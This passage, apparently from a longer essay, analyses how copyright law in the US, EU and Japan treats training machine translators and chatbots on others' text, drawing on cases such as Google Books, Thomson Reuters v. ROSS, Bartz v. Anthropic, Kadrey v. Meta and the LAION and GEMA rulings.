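The most important precedent for training is *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). Google had scanned more than 20 million library books, many of them without the copyright holders' permission. Users could search the full text but saw only snippets of about an eighth of a page. Google showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where a single snippet might be all a reader wanted. A federal appeals court in New York ruled that this was fair use. Although Google had copied whole books, it did so to provide information about them, and the snippets were a poor substitute for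 the books themselves.

The legal scholar Matthew Sag calls this kind of copying "non-expressive" because a machine copies the whole work without conveying the author's expression to any human reader. Copyright protects expression, not facts or ideas, so on this view the author loses nothing that copyright was meant to protect.

Training a translator on ordinary prose seemed to fit this description well. When Google counted "heavy rain" in Marta's blog post, it recorded a fact about English, and nobody who used the translator would read her post. The judges in the Google Books case spoke approvingly of a tool that uses the same kind of count to show how often words appear in books over time.

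This fits a parallel corpus less well, because a human translation is a creative work with its own copyright. If a user types in a sentence from the corpus, the system may return the translator's exact wording, which is expression. Raunak and Menezes's experiment suggests that clear-cut memorisation is rare, but a system that picks up a translator's choices still learns more than facts about a language. No American court seems to have ruled on this.

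Chatbots fit the description as long as they don't reproduce their training text. A model that can reproduce most of *1984* does convey the author's expression, and this is the clearest difference between chatbots and machine translation under the theory. But the difference depends on what the system can output, so a chatbot with an effective filter might still fit the description.

### A search engine for lawyers

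The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training considered a system that resembled a translator more than a chatbot. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions by quoting passages from about ten million judicial opinions. The opinions are free of copyright, and the search engine generated no text of its own.

To train it, Ross hired a company that wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. The system learned from these question-and-passage pairs much as a machine translation system learns from pairs of sentences, and it did not show the headnotes to Ross's customers.

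On the theory of non-expressive copying, Ross should have had a strong defence, and in 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, thought it might have one. *Judge Bibas rejects fair use defense in AI training* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes his view that the copying was transformative if the system "only studied the language patterns in the headnotes" to find quotations from opinions. He thought it would be different if Ross had used the headnotes to recreate Westlaw's own drafting.

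In February 2025 Bibas changed his mind and ruled against Ross. He found that Ross had used the headnotes to build a commercial rival to Westlaw, and his finding of market harm covered the market for training data, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains. Ross had gone bankrupt by then. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), a post on Sag's website, called Ross's technology "a decidedly niche application".

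The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Its advertisements compared it with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to Ross. The ruling concerned 2,243 headnotes. In the trial judge's view, Ross's contractors had copied them so closely that no reasonable juror could find they hadn't.

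The same court had been more lenient in April 2026, when it found that UpCodes, a website of building codes, was probably entitled to republish technical standards word for word once governments had made them law. The law firm Sterne Kessler explains that UpCodes had a distinct purpose, telling people what the law is, and that the standards' publisher had failed to prove that the site was taking its market. So a company may be allowed to show users a whole text for a new purpose, but may not be allowed to learn from text that users never see if it aims to replace the source.

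Applied to translation, the ruling would treat text differently depending on who owns it. A company that sells translations and trains its system on a rival's published translations looks much like Ross. If it trains on Marta's blog, it looks more like Google Books, because it isn't competing for her readers. Most translation systems learned from both kinds of text.

The ruling's treatment of licences could matter beyond this case. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court found a "rapidly developing" market for licensing headnotes as training text, and pointed out that Thomson Reuters already trained its own AI products on them. It didn't matter to the court that nobody else had yet bought a licence. The difficulty with this reasoning is that a developer deprives the owner of a licence fee only if it needed a licence, which is the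 question the court has to answer.

The reasoning would also make the legality of training depend on when it happened. In 2007 there was little or no market for ordinary web prose as training text, but Google now pays Reddit for comments. Paired translations had buyers earlier, since agencies were already trading translation memories. On this test, an early translation developer who took paired translations could be in a weaker legal position than one who took blog posts. It would be odd if a writer had a moral claim to be asked only after somebody had started paying for text like hers.

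Mills's title states this as a general rule, which goes further than the court did. The judges stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI, though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect tests of the ruling's reach almost immediately. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) and several library groups had also supported Ross, so people who care about writing and reading were on both sides.

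### Two rulings on chatbots

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other on training chatbots with books. Both called the training highly transformative, but they disagreed about competition.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use. The authors suing Anthropic argued that the model would produce a flood of competing works. Alsup replied that they might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competing works, which is close to Kaufman's comparison with human learning. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites to keep in a permanent library, and Alsup found that this was not fair use.

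The case ended in a $1.5 billion settlement, which another judge approved in July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that it covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. On Alsup's reasoning, the authors had a claim because Anthropic had used pirated copies of their books. Anthropic had also bought and scanned printed books, which he allowed. A novelist who objected only to a machine learning from her work would therefore have had no case against a company that bought a second-hand copy.

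Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later, and thought Alsup had dismissed market harm too readily. He argued that a model can help people produce countless books, far more than the few that a person who learns to write can produce. He called the resulting harm "market dilution", which might do little to a famous author but could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He expected training on copyrighted books without permission to be unlawful in many cases.

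Meta still won, because the thirteen authors had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. They had argued instead that Meta's model could reproduce their books, but tests got no more than about 50 words of any of them. They had also claimed the loss of licence fees, which Chhabria rejected as circular. Alsup had also refused to count lost fees for training, but the Third Circuit later took a different view from both judges.

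Market dilution comes closest of any legal idea to distinguishing machine translation from chatbots, because a chatbot can dilute the market for Marta's blog posts and Google Translate can't. But a publisher of translated novels might have evidence that machine translations dilute the market for its books.

The theory would be less useful to a freelance translator. The fourth factor concerns the market for an existing work, but she would never have resold her translation of last year's hotel brochure. She has lost next year's commissions instead. The moral objection about competition concerns her livelihood, which copyright protects only indirectly.

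The law is still unsettled, because the two chatbot rulings come from trial judges and don't bind other courts, and the settlement ended the *Bartz* case before any appeal court could rule on training. Jahner (2026) notes in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the lawsuits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI differ from the one against Ross, since headnotes are less creative than novels and Ross competed more directly. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers made a different claim in October 2026, accusing Anthropic of scraping their sites in breach of the terms of service and of getting around technical barriers. That complaint concerns how the developer obtained the text, so it would apply equally to a translation company that did the same.

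### Text mining in Europe

The EU has no general rule of fair use. Instead, its 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining:

- **Article 3** lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, if they have lawful access to them. Copyright owners can't opt out, and a contract can't override the exception.
- **Article 4** lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, unless the owner has reserved this right. For online content, the owner has to do so in a machine-readable way.

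These exceptions depend on who is mining and why. A university could rely on Article 3 to train an experimental chatbot on Marta's blog post even if she objected. Google would have to rely on Article 4 to train Translate on the same post, and she could stop it. European law can therefore restrict a translator more than a chatbot.

If Masakhane had been a European research organisation, the Jehovah's Witnesses' notice prohibiting text mining would probably not have prevented it from training on their magazines under Article 3. But the exception would not have let it publish the corpus for anyone to download. Article 3 also requires lawful access, so it doesn't help much with film subtitles that users have copied from discs.

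The EU's AI Act adds a duty for providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect the reservations that owners make under Article 4, as Lawenda explains. A company that builds only a translator must respect those reservations too, but it doesn't have the additional duty under the Act. This legal difference concerns how regulators supervise developers, not whether writers can refuse.

A German case tested what counts as a refusal. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had compiled a public list of nearly six billion links to online images, with their descriptions. Developers used the list to train image generators. LAION had downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from a picture agency's website to check that it matched its description, although the agency's terms prohibited automated programs from downloading images.

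The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It held that Germany's versions of both mining exceptions covered LAION's download. The agency had stated its objection in ordinary language, and Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could reliably read an objection in that form. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's highest civil court. Its decision concerned making a dataset, not training a model, and the same reasoning would have applied to a collection of sentences meant for translation research.

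A person reading the agency's terms would have understood that it objected, but LAION was entitled to go ahead because its program could not interpret them. This may be a sensible rule for companies that visit billions of pages, but it is a poor test of whether someone has refused. Lawenda estimates, however, that reservations in terms-of-service pages affect fewer than one site in a thousand in each of the five countries he studied, and that in Germany they would add only about 5% to the opt-outs that machines can already read.

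A model that memorises its training text can fall outside the mining exceptions. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music-rights society, against OpenAI, whose models had memorised the lyrics of nine well-known German songs and would repeat them on request. The judges held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, and that the exceptions allow copying for analysis but don't cover these copies. A translator that had memorised the lyrics might also breach copyright, but this would be much harder to prove because users can't ask it for the lyrics.

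### Enjoyment in Japan

Japan's copyright statute comes closest to explicitly permitting non-expressive copying. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, added in 2018, lets anyone use a work without permission, as far as necessary, for purposes other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or letting others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example. The exception doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

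Japan's copyright exception covers training a translator on novels because the developer isn't reading them for pleasure or offering them to its customers. A customer who translates a novel enjoys the one she put in, not those in the training data. Ordinary chatbot training is covered for the same reason. Guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs in 2024 describes uses that fall outside the exception, including further training meant to make a model reproduce the creative expression of particular works, and copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis, which harms an existing market. Both limits apply to translators and chatbots.

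Japanese law has allowed copying for computer analysis since 2010, years before today's chatbots. Legislators decided openly, while translation systems were still statistical, that authors have no say over uses in which nobody enjoys their work. Someone who defends both kinds of training could cite this public decision instead of inferring permission from authors' silence.

### What changes the legal answer

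To see which differences matter in law, imagine that a developer trains a chatbot instead of a translator and changes nothing else:

| Rule | Does this alone change the answer? | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, legitimate interests | Not by itself | What people expect, how sensitive the data is, safeguards |
| Singapore's 2026 guidelines | Perhaps, if the translator counts as traditional AI | Whether the data is publicly available |
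| American fair use | Sometimes, through market harm | Competition with the source, how the developer got the text |
| EU exception for research | No | Who is mining, and whether it is for research |
| EU exception for other mining | No, though the AI Act adds a duty | Whether the owner has opted out |
| Japan's Article 30-4 | No | An intention to reproduce expression, harm to an existing market |

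Two of these rules mention a specific kind of AI, but neither mentions translation or chatbots. The others depend mostly on purpose, market effect or whether the owner objected. This gives some support to critics who say that a change of use can require new permission. It gives less support to those who think the need for permission depends on whether the system is a translator or a chatbot, since a careless translation company would fare worse than a careful chatbot company under several of the rules.

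The rules are weaker evidence about who has been wronged, because the person with the complaint often doesn't hold the legal right. Thomson Reuters won its case against Ross over headnotes written by its editors, but the ruling gives those editors no say when the company trains its own systems on the headnotes. A translator who has signed away her copyright is in the same position.

The law also varies by country. A developer may be free to train on a novel in Japan, free to do so in Germany until the copyright owner objects, and sued for it in California. If using the novel without asking wrongs the novelist, it wrongs her about as much wherever the developer's servers are. Legislators also want to attract AI companies and keep rules cheap to enforce, so a law may permit something that is unfair to her.

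A law can still give people a claim they did not have before. Nobody has a natural right to make cars stop at a painted crossing, but once the law gives pedestrians priority there, a driver who ignores it wrongs them. Now that the EU lets copyright owners reserve their work, a developer who ignores a reservation overrides a refusal the owner was entitled to make, even if the owner had no such right in 2007. This is true whether the developer is building a translator or a chatbot.
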